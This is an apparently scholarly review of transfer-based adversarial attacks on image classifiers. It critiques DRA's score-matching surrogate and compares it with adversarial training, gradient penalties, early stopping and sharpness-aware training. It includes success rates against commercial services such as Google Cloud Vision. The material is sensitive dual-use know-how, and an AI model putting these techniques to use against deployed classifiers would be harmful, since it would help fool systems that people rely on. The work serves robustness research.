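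| Network tested | TTP, ResNet-50 | DRA, ResNet-50 | TTP, VGG-19 | DRA, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 83.68% | 94.23% | 46.58% | 85.65% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.58% | 93.85% | 28.55% | 80.48% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 81.27% | 91.65% | 33.75% | 75.25% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.02% | 85.18% | 28.32% | 87.25% |
| ShuffleNet | 54.18% | 92.14% | 5.97% | 82.62% |
| Inception-v3 | 46.47% | 75.93% | 14.79% | 70.58% |

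Much of the failure of Zhao and colleagues' attack on SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet was due to overfitting ResNet-50, rather than to those networks having too little in common with it. DRA started from ResNet-50 and its training data and reached success rates of 85.18% on SqueezeNet and 92.14% on ShuffleNet, which shows that perturbations able to fool both networks existed within the budget and that an attacker could find them from that starting point.

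VGG-19 is an even clearer example. With the original network as the surrogate, PGD reached the target class on other networks less than 1% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues' attack did so at most 13.79% of the time. After fine-tuning, all the rates were above 70%, so VGG-19's very poor transfer in targeted attacks is evidently not a fixed limitation of its architecture.

Zhao and colleagues' attack did slightly better than DRA only on the original ResNet-50, which it used as its surrogate. DRA reached the target class on that model 97.03% of the time. Its rate was lower because fine-tuning had changed its surrogate's parameters. This small loss is acceptable for an attack meant for other models.

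### Adversarially trained targets

Zhu and colleagues then attacked ResNet-50 networks that had been through adversarial training. The surrogate was again an ordinary ResNet-50 for PGD and its fine-tuned version for DRA:

| Largest perturbation in the target's training | PGD, untargeted | DRA, untargeted | DRA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall length 0.05 | 24.38% | 98.70% | 94.92% |
| Overall length 0.1 | 12.74% | 98.54% | 59.42% |
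| 0.5/255 per pixel value | 3.64% | 88.90% | 67.00% |
| 1/255 per pixel value | 2.88% | 63.16% | 24.22% |

The targets were trained against only very small perturbations. In the last row, the attack could change each pixel value by 16 times as much as the target's training had allowed. The gap is wider in the first two rows, where training limited the perturbation's overall length to 0.1. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 produces a perturbation with an overall length of about 24, which is 240 times that limit.

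In Zhu and colleagues' tests, DRA's untargeted success rate fell from 88.90% to 63.16% when the target's adversarial training budget doubled from 0.5/255 to 1/255, the largest they tested. Zheng, Yan and colleagues used ImageNet networks trained with a budget four times as large, 4/255. Zhu and colleagues' results therefore show that DRA can succeed against networks with very light adversarial training, but they provide little evidence about networks trained to withstand larger perturbations.

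The choice of surrogate also mattered more here than for ordinary targets. Against the network trained at 1/255, DRA's untargeted success rate was 66.62% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and 33.10% with DenseNet-201.

### Google Cloud Vision

Zhu and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. They selected 500 images that the service had labelled correctly and computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50. An untargeted attack succeeded if the true class disappeared from the list, and a targeted attack if the target class appeared.

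| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6% | 8.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues' attack | 51.8% | 19.4% |
| DRA | 86.6% | 48.6% |

This test is harder than the others in one respect, because the attackers knew neither the service's architecture nor its training data. But the scoring was more lenient. The target class could appear anywhere on the list, and the researchers also counted labels with similar meanings because Google does not use ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This may be why even plain PGD scored 8.2%, well above its rate on any network in the targeted experiments. The three attacks can still be compared, since the same rules applied to all of them.

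### What fine-tuning did to the surrogate

When Zhu and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of the gradient-matching loss, transfer changed, as it should if that loss is responsible for the gains. Positive values improved transfer, but only up to a point, and negative values, which push the gradient away from the data's score, made it much worse. The surrogates had all gone through the same kind of fine-tuning, so additional training alone can't explain the gains.

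Perturbations of the same image from different fine-tuned surrogates also correlated more strongly with each other than those from any other attack in the comparison. This is consistent with each gradient having a smaller component specific to its surrogate.

Fine-tuning the surrogate also changed how the perturbations looked. When Zhu and colleagues started from a plain grey image and removed the limit on the perturbation, targeted attacks on the fine-tuned surrogate produced recognisable features of the target class, while PGD on the original network produced something closer to noise. They also tested untargeted examples with a standard detector that uses a classifier's logits to estimate whether an image resembles the training data. DRA's examples scored as more unusual than PGD's.

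Fine-tuning lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on test images from 76.13% to 61.06%. An attacker can accept this because they need the surrogate only for its gradients. Zhu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network with three versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to be more accurate. The fine-tuned network was the least accurate surrogate in the comparison but by far the most useful to an attacker. The most accurate of the three other versions classified 80.67% of test images correctly, but PGD examples computed on it fooled Inception-v3 only 19.38% of the time, slightly less than the 20.86% from the original network.

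### The missing comparison

All five rival attacks in the main untargeted experiment used an ordinary surrogate. The three alternative versions of ResNet-50 did change the surrogate, but their developers were trying to improve classification rather than transfer. The comparisons therefore show that DRA's surrogate is much better than an ordinary one, but not that score matching is the best way to improve a surrogate, or even a particularly good way.

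The most important omission is a surrogate that has had light adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that such networks make better surrogates than ordinary ones, even though their training doesn't estimate the data's score. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* lists a "little robust surrogate" of this kind alongside DRA as a way to refine the surrogate. Zhu and colleagues already had suitable networks, because they used lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50s as targets. Running PGD on one of those networks would have shown how much DRA adds beyond light adversarial training.

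This comparison matters more because DRA lowers its surrogate's accuracy to 61.06%, below the 64.02% that Zheng, Yan and colleagues list for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255. If a lightly adversarially trained network transfers about as well, an attacker could get the same benefit from a more accurate classifier.

The comparisons also omit IAA, even though it has the same goal as DRA. A direct test would show whether 160 hours of fine-tuning raises transfer more than changing the activation function and reducing the weight of some later layers.

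### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests are useful because the developers of an attack choose its test settings and the attacks it is compared with. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* benchmarks more than 30 methods and concludes that some earlier evaluations needed fairer comparisons and a wider range of surrogate and target models.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues tested 30 transfer attacks, including DRA and IAA. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet images, and averaged the success rates over a varied set of convolutional networks and transformers, including adversarially trained ones. For untargeted attacks, they let each pixel value change by up to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 (just under 8/255), about half the change Zhu and colleagues allowed.

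DRA was still one of several methods that modify the surrogate and substantially improved transfer, including for targeted attacks. Its closest rival was the Bayesian attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate into a distribution of networks and attacks networks sampled from it. DRA did better in untargeted attacks with a cap on the change to each pixel, while the Bayesian attack did better in targeted attacks and when the budget limited the perturbation's overall length.

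SIA was the best untargeted attack overall, ahead of DRA. It leaves the surrogate unchanged and applies different transformations to different parts of the image at each step. SIA appeared after DRA, so Zhu and colleagues could not have included it in their comparison. Its success shows that an attacker can achieve high transfer without fine-tuning the surrogate, which takes much more computation than SIA does.

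In the same benchmark, Zheng, Yan and colleagues varied the perturbation budget for untargeted attacks from 0.01 to 0.08, or about 2.6/255 to 20/255. Most attacks improved at a similar rate as the budget grew. DRA and IAA were far ahead of most others at large budgets but lost more of their success at small ones. Two attacks designed to disrupt the features a network uses to recognise an object showed the same pattern.

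The researchers attribute this to the kind of perturbation each attack makes. Most attacks raise the loss with irregular noise, and a little noise may be enough to push an image into a neighbouring class. DRA and IAA are designed to make the image look less like its own class, which takes a larger change. In one example, an attack on a collection of related surrogates changed the prediction for a photograph of a dam to "groyne", a similar structure, with a budget of only 0.01. DRA and IAA left the prediction unchanged at that budget. As the researchers increased IAA's budget, the prediction changed to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble", and bubble-like shapes became visible in the perturbation.

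A single photograph can't establish the explanation, but the budget sweep shows a limit on how far Zhu and colleagues' results generalise. Their budget of 16/255 is in the upper part of the range, where DRA has its greatest advantage. They reported that DRA beat its rivals at every budget they tried, but on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 it led PGD by 18 points, compared with 45 points for the same target on ImageNet at 16/255. The datasets and surrogates differ, so the budget may not account for the whole difference. An attacker who must keep perturbations very small should still expect much less from DRA than its results at 16/255 suggest.

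## Does score matching work for the reason its authors give?

Fine-tuning a surrogate with the gradient-matching loss makes its perturbations transfer much more often. Zhu and colleagues say this happens because fine-tuning brings the surrogate's gradient closer to the score of each class, so an untargeted attack moves the image out of its class's distribution, where other networks also misclassify it. The higher transfer rates don't prove this explanation, because the loss might help in another way, such as by making the surrogate's gradients shorter or smoother.

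### What did Zhu and colleagues measure?

Transfer falls sharply when the gradient-matching loss has a negative weight, which is good evidence that the loss causes the gains. This doesn't show that the surrogate's gradient moves closer to the data's score, and Zhu and colleagues don't report the distance between them. The exact distance depends on an unknown constant, but they could have computed the other terms on held-out images before and after fine-tuning to see whether the distance fell.

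Their evidence that images leave the distribution comes mostly from the Energy test. This test computes $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ from a classifier's logits and treats a low value as a sign that an image is unusual. But a low value can also mean that no class has a high logit. Suppose one of an image's logits is 20 and the rest are far lower, so its value is about 20. If an attack lowers that logit to 8 and raises another to 9, the value drops to 9.3. The image might now be unlike any photograph, or a fairly ordinary picture near the border between two classes.

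Logits can also be a poor guide to how common an image is. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this by adding random noise to images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they interpreted an ordinary ResNet-18's logits as log densities, the noisy images came out more likely than the real ones. They used only the logit of the true class, while the Energy test combines all the logits, but both depend on logits that ordinary training doesn't fit to the data density.

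Zhu and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the features that DenseNet-121 computed for clean images and for adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. DRA's examples were more clearly separated from the clean images than PGD's were. This confirms that DRA changes the target's features more, but any attack that transfers well must do that, whether or not it makes images rare.

### Can a classifier's gradient match the class score?

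The gradient-matching loss compares two gradients that differ even for a perfect classifier. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The left side is the class score, which the loss trains the surrogate's gradient to match. The first term on the right is the gradient of a perfect classifier, and the second is the score of the data regardless of class. So even a perfect classifier's gradient has an average squared distance of $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x \log p(x)\|^2$ from the class score.

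The surrogate can't close this gap while keeping its probabilities correct. At every image, a softmax's probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero:

$$\sum_k p_\theta(k \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p_\theta(k \mid x) = \sum_k \nabla_x\, p_\theta(k \mid x) = 0$$

If we weight the class scores by the true probabilities instead, they sum to $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. A classifier with correct probabilities can therefore match all the class scores only where the overall density is flat.

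Take two equally common classes in one dimension, both with a variance of 1, one centred at −1 and the other at 1. These are the gradients for the right-hand class:

| Position | True probability of the right-hand class | Perfect classifier's gradient | Score of all the data | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| $x = 1$ | 88.1% | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| $x = 2$ | 98.2% | 0.04 | −1.04 | −1.00 |

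At $x = 2$, the classifier's gradient and the class score point in opposite directions. An untargeted attack on the perfect classifier moves the input left, towards the other class, while an attack that moves against the class score pushes it right. If the input reaches $x = 3$, the density of the right-hand class has fallen by a factor of 4.5, as intended, but the true probability of that class has risen to 99.8%, which makes the input easier to classify.

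A surrogate that matched the right-hand class score everywhere would give that class a probability proportional to $e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$. Even if this probability were 100% at $x = 1$, it would fall to 61% at $x = 2$ and 14% at $x = 3$. An attacker using this surrogate would think that moving right was working, while an accurate target would give the correct class a higher and higher probability.

The perfect classifier matches part of the class score. In this example, the average squared distance is 1 for a classifier that always answers 50% and about 0.55 for the perfect one. A classifier can reduce it further only by giving incorrect probabilities. This may be one reason fine-tuning lowered ResNet-50's accuracy so much, although other regularisers also reduce accuracy.

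An input in one dimension can move in only two directions, whereas a photograph has about 150,000 pixel values that can change. Networks may behave erratically when an image moves in directions that the training data hardly cover, and some of that behaviour could be common to many networks. So the example doesn't rule out Zhu and colleagues' explanation. But it does show that making an input rare isn't enough to fool a classifier, so they need evidence that the directions DRA finds fool classifiers because they lead out of the distribution.

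### What does the loss reward in a ReLU network?

ReLU activations cause another problem. The loss depends on the curvature of the surrogate's log-probability, but the logits of a ReLU network curve only at the kinks where their linear pieces meet. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning libraries use to compute gradients, misses this curvature because it differentiates only the linear piece that contains the image.

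To see what this can do, suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's log density is $-a|x|$ plus a constant. The true squared distance between the scores is

$$a^2 - 1.60\,a + 1$$

The exact loss is lowest at $a \approx 0.80$, where the model has a peak at the centre of the data. Its middle term comes entirely from the kink at zero. Automatic differentiation gives a squared slope of $a^2$ and zero curvature, so the computed loss is just $a^2$. Minimising that would drive $a$ to 0, which flattens the model instead of fitting it to the data.

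In a classifier, the softmax still adds some curvature. With two classes, the loss then rewards steeper logits whenever the true class's probability $p$ is between 1/3 and 1. For more than two classes, write $w_k$ for the logit gradient of class $k$ and $\bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$ for their weighted average. The loss at a single image is then

$$\|w_y - \bar w\|^2 - 2\sum_k p_k\,\|w_k - \bar w\|^2$$

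Suppose the logit gradients are perpendicular and all have length $G$, and the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over many wrong classes. The loss is then about $-(1-p)(1+3p)\,G^2$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 1, so steeper logits lower the loss at every level of confidence. A real ImageNet classifier probably lies between the two cases, because it tends to give most of the remaining probability to a few similar classes.

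This affects how we interpret the experiment with negative weights, in which transfer fell. If the surrogate used ReLU, a negative weight would have penalised steep logits on most images, so the fall would be evidence against the idea that DRA works merely by shortening gradients. But it would not be evidence for the data-distribution explanation, because the computed loss would no longer measure the distance to the data's score.

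Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned PyTorch classifiers that use ReLU, and they don't describe changing the activation function. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for robust computer vision, gives a location for DRA's code, which would show whether the implementation differs from the description. Even with ReLU, batch normalisation can give the logits some curvature during training, because it rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch, but this doesn't replace the curvature missing at the kinks.

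IAA and Srinivas and Fleuret both use softplus, which avoids the problem by spreading the curvature of each kink over a small range, where automatic differentiation can compute it. Srinivas and Fleuret's noise-based estimate of the trace could also detect kinks in a ReLU network, because the noise moves some images across them.

### Pixel limits and thin surfaces

Integration by parts also leaves a boundary term, which Zhu and colleagues remove by assuming that the density of images approaches zero far from the origin. But pixel values are bounded. If they range from 0 to 1, the density stops at those limits, where it may be high because bright skies and dark shadows put many pixel values at or near them.

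Ignoring the boundary can make score matching fit the wrong distribution, even for a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the model's score is $-a(x - \tfrac12)$. The data's score is zero inside the range, so the true squared distance between the two scores is $a^2/12$, which is lowest at $a = 0$. The computed loss is $a^2/12 - 2a$, which is lowest at $a = 12$. Minimizing this loss therefore gives a model with a peak at mid-grey, although every value is equally common in the data.

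The invented score is that of a normal distribution with variance 1/12, the same variance as the uniform data, and it points from the edges towards the middle of the data. So ignoring the boundary may distort the surrogate's score but still leave it pointing in a roughly useful direction. We could remove the boundary term by weighting each pixel's squared error by $x(1-x)$, which is zero at both limits.

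A more serious problem arises if images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Suppose they scatter around the surface with a standard deviation of $\tau$ in each perpendicular direction. At a perpendicular distance $u$, the score in that direction is $-u/\tau^2$, which has a typical size of $1/\tau$, or 100 if $\tau = 0.01$. The squared distance would then depend mainly on these perpendicular directions. The score in those directions describes how to remove faint noise from an image, but it may contain little information about what distinguishes a frog from corn.

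Score matching can also become unstable in this situation. Adding noise to the training images, the usual remedy, didn't help Srinivas and Fleuret, so they penalised the trace instead. DRA has no such penalty, but it starts from a trained classifier and trains for only 20 epochs at a low learning rate, so training may end before the instability becomes severe. If the surrogate's success depends on stopping early, the minimum of the loss can't fully explain that success.

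### Would a simpler regulariser do the same?

The derivation may fail for real networks even though the loss is useful. One of the loss's two terms is the squared length of the gradient, which researchers often penalise without reference to the data's score. Srinivas and Fleuret compared this simpler penalty with their own version of score matching, which uses the gradients of the logits. They also trained a network with what they called anti-score-matching, which increases the trace of the Hessian to make the match worse.

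One of their experiments closely resembles a targeted transfer attack. They started from random inputs and followed each network's gradient to raise the logit of a chosen class. A separately trained classifier then tried to recognise the class. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised by the separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
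| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Score matching helped the generated images transfer to another classifier, but the simpler penalty helped more and reduced accuracy less. Anti-score-matching made the images transfer much less often, even though the network trained with it was more accurate than the score-matched one, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in transfer.

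Because this experiment had no perturbation budget and didn't start from photographs, the ranking might differ in an ordinary transfer attack. Srinivas and Fleuret also report that other settings gave more accurate score-matched networks. Still, their result is a good reason to doubt that a surrogate needs score matching to learn transferable features.

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested whether one network's gradients show which pixels a different network relies on. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, replaced those with the smallest gradients with the image's mean value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the altered images. Gradients from the score-matched network and from the network with the simpler penalty identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This suggests that both regularisers make gradients better at showing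 which features an ordinary network relies on, which is what an attack needs from a surrogate's gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that score matching and adversarial training have similar effects. They note that both can act as gradient penalties and both produce gradients in which people can recognise parts of the object. If they are right, the recognisable features in DRA's targeted perturbations aren't specific evidence that its surrogate matches the data's score, since an adversarially trained surrogate could produce them too.

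Greater smoothness can't be the whole explanation, since label smoothing also makes a surrogate smoother but lowers transfer. DRA seems to increase the shared part of the surrogate's gradient relative to the private part. A gradient penalty or light adversarial training might do the same without estimating the data's score. The cross-entropy loss would keep the features that help with classification, while the regulariser would remove many of the surrogate's quirks.

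### An attack that tries to keep images likely

If adversarial examples transfer because they leave the data distribution, an attack that keeps them inside it should transfer poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep them inside it, the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' approach, in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*. They wanted adversarial examples that still work after blurring, compression or rotation. They conjectured that examples would be more robust if they remained likely under the data distribution, because clean images keep their predicted labels under more noise than adversarial examples do.

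Their attack, IGSA, leaves the surrogate unchanged. At each step, it adds 20 samples of random noise to the current image and adjusts each sample to disrupt the attack more. It then updates the perturbation so that the surrogate still predicts the target class despite this noise. The researchers expected this to find flatter regions of the loss in input space as well as more likely images.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

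| Attack | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 78.0% | 66.4% |
| IGSA | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| ILPD | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Random resizing with IGSA | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| ILPD with IGSA | 89.0% | 82.7% |

ILPD, which modifies how the attack uses the surrogate's intermediate features, did better than IGSA alone. Combining IGSA with random resizing did better on both targets than either attack alone. We can't compare these rates directly with DRA's because the surrogates, targets and numbers of steps differ, but they show that an attack designed to keep images likely can transfer well.

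The researchers also used the Energy test, on CIFAR-10. IGSA's examples had values similar to those of clean images, while other attacks' examples had much lower ones. Evidently, an attack doesn't need to lower the Energy value, as DRA does, to transfer well.

The mathematical argument for IGSA is weaker than its results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that reducing the trace of the Hessian of the target-class loss $C$ makes $\nabla C$ align better with the gradient of the data density. They conclude that the attack makes images more likely. But the attack moves against $\nabla C$, so better alignment would mean that each step lowers the density.

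A smaller trace has the opposite effect to the one claimed, as a one-dimensional example with data concentrated around zero shows. Moving against the gradient leads towards the data if $C = x^2/2$, where the trace is 1, and away from the data if $C = -x^2/2$, where the trace is −1. The evidence that IGSA keeps images in regions of high data density comes from the Energy test, which is an unreliable measure of density.

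IGSA and DRA may still be more similar than their descriptions make them seem. By Bayes' rule, an image's density within its own class can fall either because the image looks less like that class or because it becomes rarer overall. A convincing picture of corn has a very low density among photographs of frogs, but it is still an ordinary photograph. Zhu and colleagues want their targeted attack to produce images that are likely in the target class. IGSA's results therefore mainly challenge their explanation of untargeted attacks, namely that different networks fail because the image has become unusual.

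### How to find out which explanation is right

A diffusion model could make the missing measurement possible, because it explicitly estimates the data's score. A model trained on ImageNet with class labels can estimate both the score of images in a given class and the score of all the data. By Bayes' rule, the difference between these scores estimates a perfect classifier's gradient. Researchers could then measure how well a surrogate's gradient aligns with each of these three estimates.

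The surrogates should all start from the same ResNet-50 and train for the same number of epochs on the same images. One would use cross-entropy alone, and each of the others would add DRA's loss with ReLU, DRA's loss with softplus, a penalty on gradient length, or light adversarial training. Each addition should be tested at several strengths so that researchers can compare surrogates with similar gradient lengths and accuracy. Researchers would also have to match the overall size of the perturbations, since larger ones transfer better.

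A diffusion model estimates the score of images with added noise, so the researchers should compute the surrogate's gradient on the same noisy images. A noise level close to the size of the perturbation would be most relevant to the attack and would avoid the extreme scores that arise when images lie near a thin surface. The comparison should use held-out images and points along the path of the attack. For targeted attacks, it should also include the gradient for the target class at an image of another class, such as the gradient for corn at a picture of a frog, because DRA's fine-tuning never matches such gradients directly.

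If Zhu and colleagues are right, DRA should increase alignment with the class score, and this alignment should predict transfer even among surrogates with equal accuracy and gradient length. If only the perfect classifier's gradient matters, alignment with the score of all the data should not improve the prediction. If DRA only smooths the surrogate, a gradient penalty of suitable strength should give the same transfer rate, and alignment with the class score should not predict any remaining differences.

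A more direct experiment would use no surrogate. Researchers could move images against the diffusion model's class score, the score of all the data, or the difference between the two, keeping the perturbation's budget and overall size the same each time. Random noise of that size would be the baseline. If moving against the score of all the data makes images rarer but fools ordinary classifiers no more often than noise does, rarity can't be what makes perturbations transfer.

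The same diffusion model could also replace the trace calculation in DRA. The surrogate would learn to match the estimated class score directly, which would avoid both the boundary term and the missing curvature at ReLU's kinks. A second surrogate could learn to match the estimated gradient of a perfect classifier, which it can do while still predicting correct probabilities. If the second surrogate transferred as well as the first and remained more accurate, attackers would have no reason to match the class score. Diffusion models have their own quirks, so researchers should repeat the measurements with at least two separately trained models.

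## How else can the surrogate be trained so that attacks do not overfit it?

Attackers can train a surrogate in several other ways so that its perturbations transfer to other models. None of these methods estimates the data's score, and most are simpler than score matching. If they improve transfer as much, an attacker has little reason to accept the accuracy loss from score matching.

### Light adversarial training

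Ordinary training lowers the loss at each training image. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss that an attack such as PGD can find close to the image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The training budget $r$ is separate from the budget $\varepsilon$ of the later transfer attack. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, proposed training surrogates with a very small $r$. Their ImageNet surrogate used $r = 0.1$, which, if spread evenly, changes each of the 150,000 values in a colour image by about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale. The idea is that even such small changes disrupt a network's most fragile features, so it learns to rely on sturdier ones, and attacks on those also work against other models.

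In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested this surrogate, a ResNet-50, against ten ImageNet networks with an attack budget of 4/255. The surrogate raised the average untargeted success rate from 17.81% to 49.74%. Success rose from 8.0% to 40.8% on Inception-v3 and from 1.8% to 17.4% on a vision transformer. Training took four times as much computation as usual because each update first runs three steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the method took eight times as much computation as ordinary training and gained only about six points.

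A large training budget can undo the benefit. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked an image-recognition service run by Alibaba. These are the untargeted success rates:

| Surrogate | Attack budget 8/255 | Attack budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| Adversarially trained, $r = 1$ | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $r = 5$ | 15.6% | 60.0% |

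Their explanation is the trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. Suppose a training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, where the largest curvature is $\sigma$. The slope there is zero, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma r^2$$

Adversarial training therefore acts as a penalty on curvature, and the penalty is 25 times as large at $r = 5$ as at $r = 1$. The larger penalty adds little smoothness and reduces alignment more. The best $r$ varied with the dataset and the attack budget, so an attacker has to tune it on other models they have.

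### Penalising steep and changeable gradients

Another option is to penalise steepness directly. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, fine-tuned surrogates with two penalties, separately and together:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x^2 L(x,y)\|^2$$

This is Lipschitz regularisation, named after the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function changes. The gradient penalty limits how fast the loss changes, and the curvature penalty limits how fast the gradient changes. Computing the full Hessian would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues move the image a short distance $h$ along the sign of its gradient and measure the difference. For the gradient penalty they compute

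$$\left(\frac{L\big(x + h\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\, y\big) - L(x,y)}{h}\right)^2$$

The numerator is the increase in loss from one step of the fast gradient sign method. With the paper's setting of $h = 0.01$, about 2.5/255, the penalty closely resembles one-step adversarial training with a small perturbation budget. The penalty is also severe, because with $\lambda = 5$, a step that raises the loss by just 0.01 adds 5 to the training objective.

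With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an attack budget of 8/255, ten epochs of fine-tuning raised PGD's average success on ten other ImageNet networks from about 28% to 64% with the gradient penalty, 67% with the curvature penalty and 70% with both. Fine-tuning also made the surrogate's outputs far less sensitive to small changes in the image, lowering its estimated Lipschitz constant from 977 to 50. Wu and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned surrogate's accuracy.

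Written in terms of the cross-entropy loss, the gradient-matching loss is $\|\nabla_x L\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x^2 L)$. It shares the squared gradient with Lipschitz regularisation but treats curvature differently. Take one-dimensional data with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the loss is $L = cx^2/2$ plus a constant. The average squared slope is $c^2$ and the curvature is $c$, which gives:

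| Shape of the loss | Gradient penalty, $c^2$ | Curvature penalty, $c^2$ | Score matching, $c^2 - 2c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves upwards, $c = 1$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Flat, $c = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curves downwards, $c = -1$ | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both Lipschitz penalties favour a flat loss, and only the cross-entropy term stops the surrogate from becoming completely flat. Score matching favours a bowl-shaped loss around the data, with a depth that depends on how widely the data spread. If perturbations transfer because of that shape, a score-matched surrogate should produce perturbations that transfer better than those from a Lipschitz-regularised surrogate of similar steepness. Wu and colleagues didn't include DRA in their comparison, but their results show that a penalty unrelated to the data's score can more than double transfer on ImageNet.

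### Stopping the training early

The method that takes the least compute is to train the surrogate for less time. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained networks for 90 epochs, saved a copy after each epoch and tried the copies as surrogates. They attacked CIFAR-10 images using I-FGSM with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Adversarial examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of five separately trained targets to between 21.60% and 35.42%, while examples from a copy saved earlier in training reduced it to between 2.13% and 5.61%.

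The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where Miller and Vosoughi ran the attack with momentum. Stopping early cut GoogLeNet's accuracy under attack from 30.73% to 18.21% when the surrogate was DenseNet-121, but made almost no difference when it was MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-10, the best epoch was nearly always the same for every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models without querying the real target.

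Early stopping probably doesn't work for the reason Miller and Vosoughi expected, which was that a surrogate that hasn't overfitted its training data should have a simpler decision boundary. Their "fully trained" surrogate was the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images, so it was still getting better at classification after its best epoch for transfer. Gubri and colleagues saw the same thing on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy rose at the end of training while transfer fell. Late in training, a network can evidently pick up features that help it classify new images but that other networks don't use, so a perturbation can overfit the surrogate even when the surrogate hasn't overfitted its training data.

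Miller and Vosoughi's measurements fit the smoothness and alignment account better. In four of the five architectures, the curvature of the loss in input space had a local minimum at the best epoch for transfer. Curvature and gradient alignment, together with the surrogate's architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. Momentum also helped less when the surrogate's curvature was low, as we would expect if momentum works by carrying the attack past peaks that only the surrogate has.

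### Flat regions of parameter space

Gubri and colleagues found evidence against other researchers' proposal that early stopping keeps the surrogate mostly robust because networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. They trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the proposal were right, attacks should transfer less well as training continues on the robust version, and better as it continues on the non-robust version. Instead, transfer from both surrogates peaked at about the same epochs and then declined. Early-stopped surrogates also worked best against targets trained on either version.

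The peaks came just after a cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. When Gubri and colleagues moved the cut to epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, although the peak was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25. There was no peak when the learning rate stayed constant. At each cut, the loss became much flatter in parameter space, meaning that small changes to the trained weights raised it less. As training continued, the loss slowly became sharper again and transfer fell.

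They think large updates bounce the network from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. Once the updates are made smaller, the network descends into the valley, and with more training it settles into a deep, narrow minimum where what it has learned is too specific to transfer well.

If so, an attacker could train to the end and steer away from the narrow holes. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, does this by lowering the worst loss among nearby settings of the weights:

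$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\nu\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \nu)$$

It resembles adversarial training with the weights perturbed instead of the image. Each update takes one step uphill in parameter space, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights, which doubles the computation. Gubri and colleagues used a much larger $\rho$ than is usual when accuracy is the goal. These are the average success rates on ten targets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an attack budget of 4/255:

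| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 56.06% | 17.81% | 1 |
| Stopped early | 70.16% | 19.97% | 0.36 (CIFAR-10), 0.77 (ImageNet) |
| Averaged weights | 60.26% | 20.83% | 1 |
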